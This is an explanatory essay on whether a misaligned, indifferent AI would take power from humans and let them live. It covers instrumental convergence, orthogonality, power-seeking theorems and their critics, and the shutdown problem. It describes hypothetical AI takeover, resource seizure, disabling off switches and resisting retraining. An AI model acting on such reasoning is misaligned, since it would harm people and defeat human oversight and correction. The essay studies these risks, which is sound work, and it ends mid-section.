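# Why a misaligned AI might remove humans from power, and whether it would spare their lives

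## What the argument says

AI systems may become more capable than the people who build them. Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that if such a system had the wrong goals, it would have a reason to take power away from humans. They also argue that it would have no reason of its own to keep humans alive or living well. These two central claims have different support, and it is possible to accept one and reject the other.

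People who find the argument worrying disagree about how bad the result would be and how likely it is. *The Problem* (2024), from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives human extinction as the expected outcome if researchers use anything like current methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 percent, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 percent. By catastrophe he means disempowerment, in which humans lose the ability to decide their collective future, whether or not anyone dies.

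### Goals, hatred and indifference

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach a final goal. Money is an instrumental goal for most people. Filing a tax return is another, an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Hardly anyone has an urge to file one, but doing so avoids trouble that would get in the way of nearly everything else.

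Saying that an AI "wants" something doesn't have to imply that it feels anything. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung treats attributing a goal to a system as describing a pattern in its behaviour. In this sense, a program that keeps playing towards checkmate has checkmate as a goal.

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers did not intend and would not endorse. It might still have some use for living humans, for example if it was meant to keep people healthy but instead tries to keep them cheerful. The argument is mostly about indifferent AIs, a narrower kind whose final goals give human welfare no positive or negative weight.

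The standard example comes from Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which describes a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists any attempt to change that goal and turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Nobody expects this particular AI to exist. Bostrom chose the goal because it is arbitrary and includes neither helping nor harming people.

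The argument concerns an AI that is indifferent to humans, not one that hates its makers, as machines in films tend to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of atoms that it can use for something else, a remark people still repeat. Similarly, a construction firm that drains a marsh can kill the frogs there without having anything against them. Indifference is worse than hatred in that an enemy with a grievance might accept an apology, but better in that an indifferent AI gains nothing from suffering itself.

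### The premises

The argument has two halves. The first concerns power.

1. The AI's final goals give human welfare no weight.
2. Power would help the AI to reach those goals.
3. Humans hold power, and they can interfere with the AI: they can switch it off, retrain it or build rivals to it.
4. The AI is able to take this power from humans and keep it.
5. So the AI has a reason to take it.

The second half keeps premise 1 and asks what happens to the people.

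6. Keeping people alive and well costs something that the AI could use for its own goals.
7. Nothing in the AI's goals repays that cost.
8. So the AI has no reason of its own to pay it.

Premise 2 draws on instrumental convergence, the thesis that a few instrumental goals, such as survival, resources and power, serve a very wide range of final goals. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro described an early version in 2008 under the name "basic AI drives", and Bostrom gave the thesis its current name in 2012.

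Premise 4 is a large assumption. Some writers simply stipulate it, while others describe the kind of system they mean. Carlsmith's argument covers AI with three properties: it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion; it makes and carries out plans; and its picture of the world is accurate enough to show what gaining power would do for it. Carlsmith contrasts losing control of such a system with an ordinary accident such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not actively resist the cleanup.

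Steps 5 and 8 are conclusions about reasons, not predictions, since a reason to take power can be outweighed by other considerations, such as the risk of failing or the attraction of a deal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, report a bolder version of the argument, in which an AI that has a good instrumental reason to disempower humanity, and is able to do it, will do it. They defend this reasoning as credible but say that it is not established. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) grants that a superintelligence would probably ignore human interests and that humans could hardly protect themselves against it, but denies that this guarantees a catastrophe. Predicting that an AI will take power requires comparing what it could expect from a takeover with what it could expect without one.

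For the second half of the argument, Yudkowsky describes leaving people alive as an "opportunity cost", because the atoms in a person could have been made into paperclips. This description appears in a list of premises that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quotes and answers, though Caplan agrees that AIs are not "automatically nice". Premise 7 can fail if people are useful to the AI, for instance as workers, but this protects them only while they remain useful. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi and which cooperates with humans because cooperation yields more digits. It stops cooperating once it expects to get more digits by destroying humans.

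Premise 1 matters less to the first half of the argument, that the AI would take power, than to the second, that it would not spare people's lives. In the first half, the premise mostly removes a reason for the AI to hold back. An AI that cared a great deal about people might still want power, perhaps because it expected to govern better than they do, so the case for a takeover can survive quite large changes to what the AI wants. In the second half, even a slight concern for human survival would give the AI some reason to keep people alive. Whether that reason is enough depends on how much the AI would have to give up to do so.

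### Losing power, dying and living worse

People discussing AI risk often fail to distinguish between humans losing power and humans being killed. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, found the same chain of reasoning in 12 speakers. In that reasoning, an AI with misaligned goals seeks to preserve itself and acquire resources, and eventually "competes against, overrides, or displaces humanity", causing extinction or catastrophic harm. But overriding people is not the same as killing them, and three invented cases show how much the two outcomes can differ.

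Suppose an AI seizes the armies, power grids and courts without casualties, and then runs everything well. Most people are richer and healthier than before, but humans can never again change any decision that matters. Writers disagree about how bad this would be. Carlsmith leaves open whether humans should always keep power, but objects to AI systems imposing disempowerment on them. The philosopher Morgan Luck, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), suggests that domination by a friendly AI might not be so bad.

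Suppose the AI expects resistance and releases an engineered virus to break it, killing a billion people. Once in control, the AI has no further reason to kill, and the survivors go on farming. These deaths belong to the first half of the argument because they are a means of taking power. They could happen even if the AI would have let everyone live afterwards.

Finally, suppose no AI seizes anything. AI-run companies buy up farmland and electricity for their factories, at prices ordinary people cannot match. Governments remain in office and could step in, but do too little. Some people starve, and others live in poverty. The second half of the argument is enough to explain these deaths.

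In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki make a similar distinction. They define permanent disempowerment as something people could survive and even prosper under, and they note that it need not begin with an acute disaster. They hold predictions of extinction to a higher standard. Because people live all over the world in very different circumstances, and some of them adapt, anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why survival fails everywhere. Evidence that an AI would take power does not meet that standard.

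### Could something so intelligent have such a goal?

Premises 1 and 4 together describe an AI clever enough to defeat humanity and devoted to something like paperclips. Many people find this combination absurd because they think anything that clever would notice that paperclips do not matter much.

Bostrom's answer is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The thesis's name compares intelligence and goals to two axes at right angles, where an agent's position on one does not fix its position on the other. Bostrom allows exceptions, such as a mind that badly wanted to be stupid, which might not remain intelligent for long. The argument depends on the thesis because no AI could satisfy premises 1 and 4 at once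 if high intelligence always brought good goals. Bostrom later developed the whole argument at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014).

One objection is that if there are objective moral facts, a superintelligence should be better than humans at discovering them and, having discovered them, should give up a goal such as making paperclips. *Against Coercion* (2026), for example, argues that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will adopt objective values whether or not its designers want it to.

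In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that the objection requires three assumptions: an objectively true morality exists (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it (moral cognitivism, in Häggström's usage), and knowing it compels the agent to act on it (moral internalism). He calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. Even if all three assumptions held, human survival would not be guaranteed, because it would also depend on what the true morality required. If it required only maximizing pleasure, a superintelligence might convert all matter, including human brains, into whatever arrangement yields the most pleasure per kilogram.

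Still, many philosophers hold these assumptions. Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 65 percent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 percent towards internalism. Bostrom replies that the thesis is about intelligence, which may fall short of full rationality. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future pains unless they will fall on a Tuesday, and called this attitude irrational. Even if Parfit was right, the man could still be a brilliant planner, and the argument requires only that an AI could plan that well while pursuing an irrational goal.

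Dung goes further and grants the objector a strong form of internalism. On Dung's reading, internalism is a claim about when someone counts as sincerely judging that an act is wrong. Internalists accept that a person could write excellent ethics papers and feel no pull towards decent behaviour, but they deny that such a person makes genuine moral judgements. They could likewise say that an AI which announced that killing is wrong, and then killed everyone to make paperclips, had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but it would still have killed everyone. This seems right, and it means the objection does little to guarantee that an AI would spare people.

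A narrower objection is that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) accept both that superintelligent AI would be out of human control and that the orthogonality thesis holds, but only by reading the word differently in each claim. To escape human control, an AI needs general intelligence of the human kind, and more of it. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. A chess program that considers only chess moves endangers nobody. To become dangerous, it has to look beyond the board and realise that it would win more games with more computing power, or with all humans dead. It seems arbitrary to Müller and Cannon to suppose that the program could realise this but could not ask, as humans do, whether winning at chess is worth it.

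Häggström replies that there is a principled place to draw the line. The AI can consider whether paperclips are worth making, but its present goal is the only standard it has for deciding. If it considers switching from paperclips to preserving ecosystems, it will work out which choice leads to more paperclips, and it will nearly always keep its current goal. The same standard easily justifies thinking about computing power. Häggström describes an exception in which a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it meets unless the paperclip maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and offers it 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it agrees. The maximiser agrees because doing so leads to more paperclips.

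This reply works best for an AI with a single clear goal. Häggström concedes that it is somewhat circular, since it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what the objector doubts. Bostrom had noted in 2003 that the reasoning need not apply to humans, whose competing drives often leave no top goal to protect. An AI that came out of training with similarly competing drives might well revise its goals on reflection. This is a real gap in the reply, but nothing ensures that the revised goals would favour humans.

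The argument so far concerns only what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that defenders move from "possible" to "likely" without justification, which is a fair criticism when someone offers the thesis alone as evidence of danger. In practice, high intelligence might tend to come with certain values, even if it could be combined with others in principle. Dung discusses a suggestion by the philosopher Peter Railton that sensitivity to evidence and sensitivity to moral considerations develop together. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic, because what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. But an organism can value its own survival without caring whether others survive. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* makes a similar case for AI, arguing that competition would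 favour systems that value intelligence itself, but concludes that this would not guarantee compatibility with humans.

Dung replies to Railton that a system can be skilled at moral reasoning without caring about the answer. Dung also points to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some outcomes over others. It can make systems excellent at earning almost any reward, including game-playing systems that move in circles indefinitely because circling scores points. Dung says it is an open question whether training on almost any reward could also produce the much broader abilities of a superintelligence. If it could not, training for those abilities would itself narrow the range of goals a superintelligence could have, and how safe that made it would depend on whether the remaining goals gave any weight to people.

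## Whether power is useful for almost any goal

The argument depends on power being useful to an AI whatever it wants. The drives Omohundro lists for AI systems include protecting themselves, keeping their goals, improving themselves and gathering resources. Bostrom quotes his definition of drives as tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". So from the beginning, the claim was about what happens if nobody acts to prevent it.

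Bostrom lists five things that are useful for almost any goal: survival, keeping one's final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. An agent that survives can keep working on its goal. If an agent that wants paperclips later stops wanting them, fewer will probably be made. Intelligence and technology help an agent do more with what it already has, and with good enough technology, it can use matter and energy for almost any project.

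Bostrom qualifies the list. Software that can copy itself need not care what happens to any one copy. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Some animals also come to need less intelligence, such as the sea squirt larva, which digests part of its brain after attaching itself permanently to a rock. And an agent that arrives after its rivals have claimed everything within reach may gain nothing by trying to expand.

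*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the claim that almost any goal gives an agent reason to keep that goal. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to pursue any goal it has, because it no longer has the old one. Häggström's point about changing goals answers this, because the agent decides whether to change its goal while it still has the old one, and judges by that goal. The dispute does not affect the case that an agent would seek survival and resources, which matter more to a takeover than keeping goals does.

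Neither list includes power itself. Later writers added it or treated it as what the other items have in common. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that a dead agent has no power to pursue its goals, and that resources, information and intelligence all increase that power. How much this shows depends on what it means for something to help with a goal. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's reasoning requires an account of this. The mathematical versions below use one such account, which compares the expected value of what the agent can achieve.

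### From useful to catastrophic

Bostrom's thesis is that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes these two claims from each other and from a third, much stronger one, that a wide range of agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Only the third claim supports a prediction of takeover.

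Two examples about money show how large the gaps are. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, would find a billion dollars useful but will not try to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. Thorstad would also find money useful but would not rob a bank, even if guaranteed to get away with it, because Thorstad also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

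The difference matters for an indifferent AI, which by definition lacks one of Thorstad's scruples, concern for the welfare of others. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs with nation-states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, partly because a state may give modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. An indifferent AI would give it no weight. It might still have other scruples, such as a rule against breaking the law, since that rule concerns its own conduct rather than anyone's welfare. It also faces Gallow's question of whether power is worth what it takes to get it.

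Thorstad doubts that misalignment alone is enough to make an AI disempower humans. An AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans, or value something else so much that it outweighed that harm. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, imagines a system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone alive tumours to run more trials. Thorstad proposed this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best available, and it refused, giving the right moral reasons.

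That is decent evidence that AI systems will understand what people mean by such a request. It is weaker evidence about what a system would do if it had the means because, as Dung argues against Railton, a system can reason well about morality without caring about the answer. This part of Thorstad's case is also only about how likely anyone is to build an indifferent AI, not about what such an AI would do.

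### A theorem about most goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to prove a version of instrumental convergence. It models the world as a finite set of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which takes it to another state, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function, which represents the agent's goal, gives every state a number. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards. At 0 it looks only one step ahead, and near 1 it values distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones. The agent is optimal, meaning it always acts to get the largest discounted total.

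Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power that a state gives the agent, they take many possible reward functions, work out the best total the agent could get from that state under each one, and average the results:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average, over reward functions R, of [V<sub>R</sub>(s) − R(s)]

Here V<sub>R</sub>(s) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get from state s when the goal is R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent doesn't control where it starts. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

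Suppose an AI can switch itself off or stay on. If it stays on, it can enter any one of four rooms, where it will remain for good. Counting being switched off, that makes five final outcomes. If we give each outcome an independent random value between 0 and 1 and ignore what happens on the way, each is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is best four times in five.

The power formula also gives the AI more power in the hall than in the off state. In the off state, the AI collects some reward r at every step, which adds up to r/(1 − γ). Subtracting r and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves r, which is a random number between 0 and 1 and so averages 1/2. In the hall, the same steps leave the reward of the best room, which is the highest of four such numbers and averages 4/5.

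In their proof, Turner and colleagues count goals by reshuffling which states get which rewards, so they need no random draws. Any five different values, say 9, 7, 4, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the five outcomes in 120 orders. In 24 of them the 9 lands on the off state, and in the other 96 it lands on a room. Suppose the futures open after one action include a relabelled copy of the futures open after another, and the agent cannot reach either set by some third route. Then, for any reward function, at least as many of its reshufflings favour the action with more futures as favour the other.

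The same idea applies to shutdown. If an agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, then for any given permanent state, most reshufflings of its rewards make it better to end up somewhere else. Models of this kind usually represent shutdown as a single permanent state, so for most reward functions the optimal agent avoids it. In the video game Pac-Man, where touching a ghost kills the player, most reward functions make it best to avoid immediate death, even though most of them don't resemble the game's actual score.

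Turner and colleagues also describe some limits. If rewards follow the same distribution in every state and the agent looks only one step ahead, it has no bias towards the option that leads to more possible futures, because either next state is equally likely to carry the larger reward. Their appendix also describes an environment in which most reward functions do better without gaining power. This can happen because power is an average across goals, so a few goals with a great deal to gain can raise it even when most goals are better served by another option.

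### Comparing positions without knowing the goal

Tarsney thinks this is partly right, but that the existing theorems assume too much, in particular that the agent adds up discounted rewards over time. Tarsney instead uses decision trees, which have points where the agent chooses, points where chance determines what happens next, and final outcomes at the tips. The agent can value those outcomes in any way. Each plan for moving through the tree gives each outcome some probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

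Tarsney models ignorance about the agent's goal by drawing its values at random under three weak conditions: no outcome is favoured in advance, no pattern of values is ruled out, and the agent is practically certain to care about something. If one position offers every lottery that another offers, plus others, an agent with random values is strictly more likely to choose the first. Survival roughly fits this description, because a dead agent has only the lottery that results from its doing nothing, and a living agent could usually get much the same lottery by doing nothing.

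A stronger result holds for a position that gives the agent more options of every kind, as extra money, energy or computing power might. Almost every randomly chosen agent prefers such a position and would accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

Both results are fairly elementary, as Tarsney admits, and real choices seldom fit them exactly, because nearly every real action closes off some options. A more general measure of power would compare positions that offer different lotteries and still predict what a random agent will do. Tarsney proves by example that no such measure covers every case. The example below uses five outcomes.

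Suppose the agent faces five possible outcomes and can choose between two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other four equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/7, leaving the others at 1/7 each. If the agent is easy to please and finds four outcomes perfect (worth 1) and one worthless (worth 0), it does better in the first position, where ruling out the bad outcome gives it an expected value of 1, compared with 6/7 in the second. If it is hard to please and finds only one outcome perfect, it does better in the second position, where raising the probability of that outcome gives it 3/7, compared with 1/4 in the first. Neither position is more powerful in a sense that would predict the agent's choice, because the choice depends on its goal.

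The problem shrinks as the available power grows. Absolute power would be the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, so no agent that maximises expected value could prefer anything to it. Nobody will ever have that much power, but coming close would be nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about AIs with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, unless they can expect to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a lot to get it. It might predict rather little in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people cannot hope for near-absolute power and seeking power is very risky.

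So the instrumental convergence thesis is most informative about an AI that could take power from humans and keep it, as premise 4 describes. Someone who finds premise 4 far-fetched should also give the thesis less weight.

### Where the four in five comes from

Gallow also draws goals at random, for an imaginary superintelligence named Sia, but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. In a single choice between two acts, with no further choices to follow, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, whatever the acts are. This is consistent with the example of the five outcomes, where the bias towards staying on came entirely from the AI's ability to pick its room later. If the hall is removed, so that staying on puts the AI in one of the four rooms by chance, staying on is better only half the time, because the average of four random values is as likely to fall below a fifth value as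 above it.

With three or more acts to choose from, Gallow does find a bias even in single choices. Under a slightly stronger assumption about how the goals are drawn, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Given Sia's goals, an act with one certain result may be wonderful or terrible, while an act with many possible results tends to fall near the middle, and the best act on a list is more often one of the extreme ones. The effect can be mild. In Gallow's example with three acts, the probabilities of Sia choosing each one are about 38, 33 and 29 percent.

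Gallow finds two more biases in choices made in several steps: one towards keeping one's present desires, which is on Bostrom's list, and one towards acts that offer more choices later. Gallow finds none towards survival, intelligence, technology or resources as such. Protecting Sia's life might even leave more to chance than ending it, if Sia is a new and disruptive presence in the world. Seeking power can also delay a goal. If Sia wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to acquire advanced technology would only delay the delivery.

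Gallow and Tarsney disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. They agree that an agent with unknown goals leans towards keeping choices open. They disagree about whether to call this power, and Gallow is right that keeping choices open and having power are not always the same. Thorstad, drawing on Gallow, adds that disempowering humans might close off options, because it could leave an AI with fewer agents to interact with. That would be true if the AI killed everyone, but an AI that took control and let people live would mainly give up futures in which humans are free to refuse it.

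One reader objected online that in any long sequence of choices, most random goals would make it worthwhile to gain control early and use it later. Gallow answered that this depends on how Sia handles a sequence. Sia might fix a complete plan at the start and stick to it, which turns the whole sequence into one big choice, or it might decide step by step, taking its own later decisions into account. Gallow was very unsure what Sia would do in the reader's example. With the hall and the four rooms, both methods give four in five. They give different answers in more unusual cases, such as when someone has already predicted what Sia will choose and rewarded it accordingly. The threat of a takeover seems unlikely to depend on such cases, but nobody has shown that it doesn't.

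### Shutdown is not conquest

Thorstad makes three objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues. One is that the theorem concerns shutdown, but the argument needs a claim about conquest. The theorem would help to explain why people could not simply switch off an AI that was already trying to disempower humanity, but it does not show that an AI would try to do so. Another is that power in the theorem's sense does not have to come at anyone's expense. An agent has more of it when it is better placed to achieve its goals, which might be to benefit humanity or save the whales.

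Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that look far enough ahead tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they add that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers anyone else. Tarsney also leaves that question open, using the example of a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, and all are so meek that they would accept any toppings somebody proposed. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Once people want different things and will not give way, one person's power starts to limit another's.

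This objection succeeds against the theorem taken alone. Thorstad also says that the argument would work if the AI saw disempowering humanity as necessary for avoiding shutdown. Humans can indeed shut the AI down, and an indifferent AI would want different things than they do. But the AI might also avoid shutdown by hiding, or by being too useful to switch off. We cannot tell by counting goals which of these three options would require the AI to give up the least.

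### Dreamland

The theorem treats shutdown as one state among many. Thorstad replaces that state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the AI does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and which it can never leave. In the earlier example, suppose Dreamland has sixteen states and the hall still has four rooms. The best of the twenty outcomes then lies in Dreamland four times in five, the same odds that earlier favored the hall. By the theorem's own logic, most AIs would therefore enter Dreamland.

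Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two bad choices. They can accept that most AIs would enter Dreamland, in which case teaching AIs about Dreamland removes the danger. Or they can say that a clever AI would see that the sixteen states are nearly the same. But then the number of states on each side was never a good guide to what an AI would do, and the original result about shutdown is unsupported.

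The second answer is clearly right, but it limits what the theorem shows. An AI that wants paperclips will value all sixteen states alike, since none of them contains a paperclip. Only an AI that cared which sheep it was counting would have a reason to prefer Dreamland. So the figure of four in five means nothing until someone has decided which outcomes count as different, and that depends on what the AI cares about.

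A simpler argument remains. If an AI's goal concerns the outside world, it would give up its influence over that world by switching itself off or by retiring to Dreamland. This argument assumes that the goal concerns the outside world, which seems fair for systems that people build to get things done, and it no longer relies on ignorance about the goal. Tarsney's comparison is also less exposed to the objection than the theorem is, because it depends on whether one position offers everything another does, not on the number of outcomes. An AI that could enter Dreamland whenever it liked would give up no final outcome by staying outside for a while.

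### Reshuffled goals

Thorstad's remaining objection, which is the most fundamental, is that an AI acts on the values it actually has. Suppose an AI values being shut down at 3 and every other outcome at 2 or less. Most ways of reassigning those values among the outcomes would make it avoid shutdown, but with its actual values it would choose shutdown. The number of reassignments that favor avoiding shutdown matters only if the AI could easily have ended up with one of them.

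Thorstad compares a superintelligence to a person deciding how to treat an old lady at a crossing. Thorstad values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a robber, and if blackmail and murder are also options, most ways of reshuffling the numbers favour a crime. This doesn't mean that Thorstad came close to becoming a criminal, because upbringing and moral learning made those other values unlikely, however many of them favour crime. Thorstad expects something similar of a superintelligence that has learned its values in a reasonable, if imperfect, training environment.

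Turner and colleagues partly concede the point. They note that some reshufflings may be likelier than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify good rewards, though they warn that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage bad forms of power-seeking. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) calls the general fault "designer neutrality", meaning that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build AI systems, even though we want to know what those people's choices are likely to produce.

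The objection shows that a count of possible goals is not a probability. But it supports optimism less than it may seem to, because Premise 1 supposes an AI that came out of training without any concern for people, so the moral learning that Thorstad relies on has already failed. The AI's goals also come from its training rather than a random draw, and developers train AI systems to finish tasks. Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, which Tarsney repeats, applies to nearly all such goals. The case for expecting an AI to value its own survival is therefore stronger when it starts from the kinds of goals people try to give AI systems than when it assumes we know nothing about the AI's goals.

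That reasoning suggests an AI would seek to survive and to gain some useful resources. It doesn't show that the AI would seek world domination, because getting a cup of coffee usually doesn't require it.

### Agents that fall short of the best

Real AI systems are not optimal, so the theorem seems not to apply to them. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption of optimality. They consider any decision procedure with an adjustable setting, such as the reward function in training, and call it retargetable if changing the setting can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. In the hall example, any setting that makes the AI switch itself off can be turned into four settings that make it stay on, by swapping the value of being off with the value of any one of the four rooms. Turner and Tadepalli prove that if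 every setting that favours the smaller set of outcomes has n such swaps, and the swaps never produce the same new setting twice, then at least n times as many settings favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

This covers many kinds of agents, including one that learns by trial and error and often gets things wrong, but not one that does the same thing under every setting. Turner and Tadepalli show the difference with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. DQN, a well-known learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so none of the rewards they consider can send it elsewhere. Better explorers, such as Go-Explore, can learn to fetch a key from the first room or a sword from another, depending on which earns more reward. They suggest that more capable methods are generally more retargetable. Developers want retargetability,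 because a training method that could only produce room-cleaning robots would have limited use.

What the setting changes also matters. Suppose the agent must press "down" to survive the first second of the game. If the setting changes which later outcomes the agent wants, most settings lead it to press "down". But most settings lead it to press something else, and die, if they only change which of five buttons it likes best. Turner and Tadepalli regard an agent that only has favorite buttons as less worrying and also less useful.

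The 2022 theorem answers the objection that only a perfect maximiser would seek power, but not Thorstad's objection, because it still counts settings and gives no reason to think that developers will choose among them blindly. Turner and Tadepalli say their results do not apply, or are no cause for concern, if the AI shares human interests, is not retargetable, or is retargetable only over actions.

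Turner has since lost much of the original enthusiasm. The 2022 paper already warns, in a footnote, that training with a reward does not necessarily produce a system that pursues that reward. The reward changes the network during training, but it does not settle what the finished network will aim at in new situations. Turner later came to think that reasoning about optimal policies had been a mistake and that the thousands of hours spent proving the theorems were misdirected, though Turner still found the theorems somewhat interesting. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) says there is no good evidence that future language models will endanger humanity on their own initiative, without anyone giving them a large-scale task. The same post lists remaining worries, including that people will turn AI models into agents and set them to work on large projects. Companies now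 do this routinely, so the exception applies to many uses of AI.

These doubts are about whether training produces the kind of agent the theorems describe. The theorems would still apply, with all the limits above, to an AI that did plan ahead to achieve some goal.

### When an AI has no stake in the human part of the world

An older and simpler result applies better to the indifferent AI than any of these. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published it in 2015, and Thorstad's 2024 paper sets it out in detail. Their model divides the universe into regions. An agent assigns a value to the state of each region, adds these values up, and can move resources between regions. In some plans, which they call "cheap lunches", the agent gets back all the resources it put into a region, and sometimes more.

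Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an agent with no preferences about a region loses nothing by taking resources from it, as long as it gains more than it uses up. If those resources would let it do better elsewhere, its best plan always involves taking something from the region. They also prove a version for an agent that does care about the region, where c is the most that any change there could matter to it. That agent still takes the resources if using them elsewhere would gain it more than c.

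Thorstad finds this plausible and unsurprising, since people who care nothing for coffee beans grind them up every morning. But Thorstad says the argument about AI was supposed to cover a wide variety of agents, including ones that care about humans, and that designers could simply give the human region a large weight, so that the agent would move resources there. Both points are fair, but they concern AIs that care about humans. For an indifferent AI, the weight on the human region is zero, and the theorem requires only that the AI has some use for what humans hold and can get it using fewer resources than it gains. The theorem then doesn't depend on reshuffling goals or counting outcomes.

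The theorem's claim is narrower than the claim that almost any agent would seize power, and much harder to dispute. Because it concerns resources, it bears on whether people would keep what they live on as well as whether they would stay in charge. But the theorem assumes that the machine can gain more resources than it uses up in acquiring them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that anyone who expects such a machine to leave humans alone has to argue that the resources are not worth what it would take to acquire them. Someone who expects it to attack likewise has to argue that the resources are worth acquiring despite human resistance and the risk of losing.

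## How human control gets in an AI's way

People can switch an AI off, change its goals, build a rival to it, and withhold the money, chips and electricity it wants to use. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem leaves these abilities out, because it treats humans only as a region of the universe with resources in it. An AI with a goal in the outside world would usually be better able to achieve it if people lost any of these abilities. Whether this gives the AI a reason to remove people from power depends on whether it could get the same benefit more easily, for instance by hiding.

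### Switching it off

Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch a cup of coffee, and there is a 5 percent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. As Russell remarked, it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. If nothing else can go wrong, disabling the switch raises its chance of success from 95 to 100 percent, so it has a reason to do this even without any fear of being off. The robot may not even need to work this out. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites an argument by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong that a learning system may learn to disable its off button if people keep interrupting it.

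The shutdown problem is the problem of building an AI that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently (Thornley 2024, *The shutdown problem*). Thornley proves three theorems about why this is hard.

In the first theorem, the AI can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and its choice affects only the chance of a press. The AI will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and to cause one if it prefers what happens when the button is pressed. The theorem assumes that the AI thinks at least one step ahead, has consistent preferences, favors better chances of getting what it prefers, and does not mind tampering itself. Even a tiny preference is enough, because tampering has no downside for the AI in this setting.

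An AI with no preference about the button would escape the first theorem, but the second suggests that a useful AI will seldom lack such a preference. Thornley imagines an AI that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in a life of a given length. Suppose it is indifferent between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 4. Then it must prefer a long life with 5 facts to the short life with 3. Each short life can therefore tie with at most one long life. Of the 36 possible pairs of one short and one long life, at most 6 are ties, and the AI has a preference in the other 30 or more. This assumes what Thornley calls Completeness, which means that given any two options, the AI either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.

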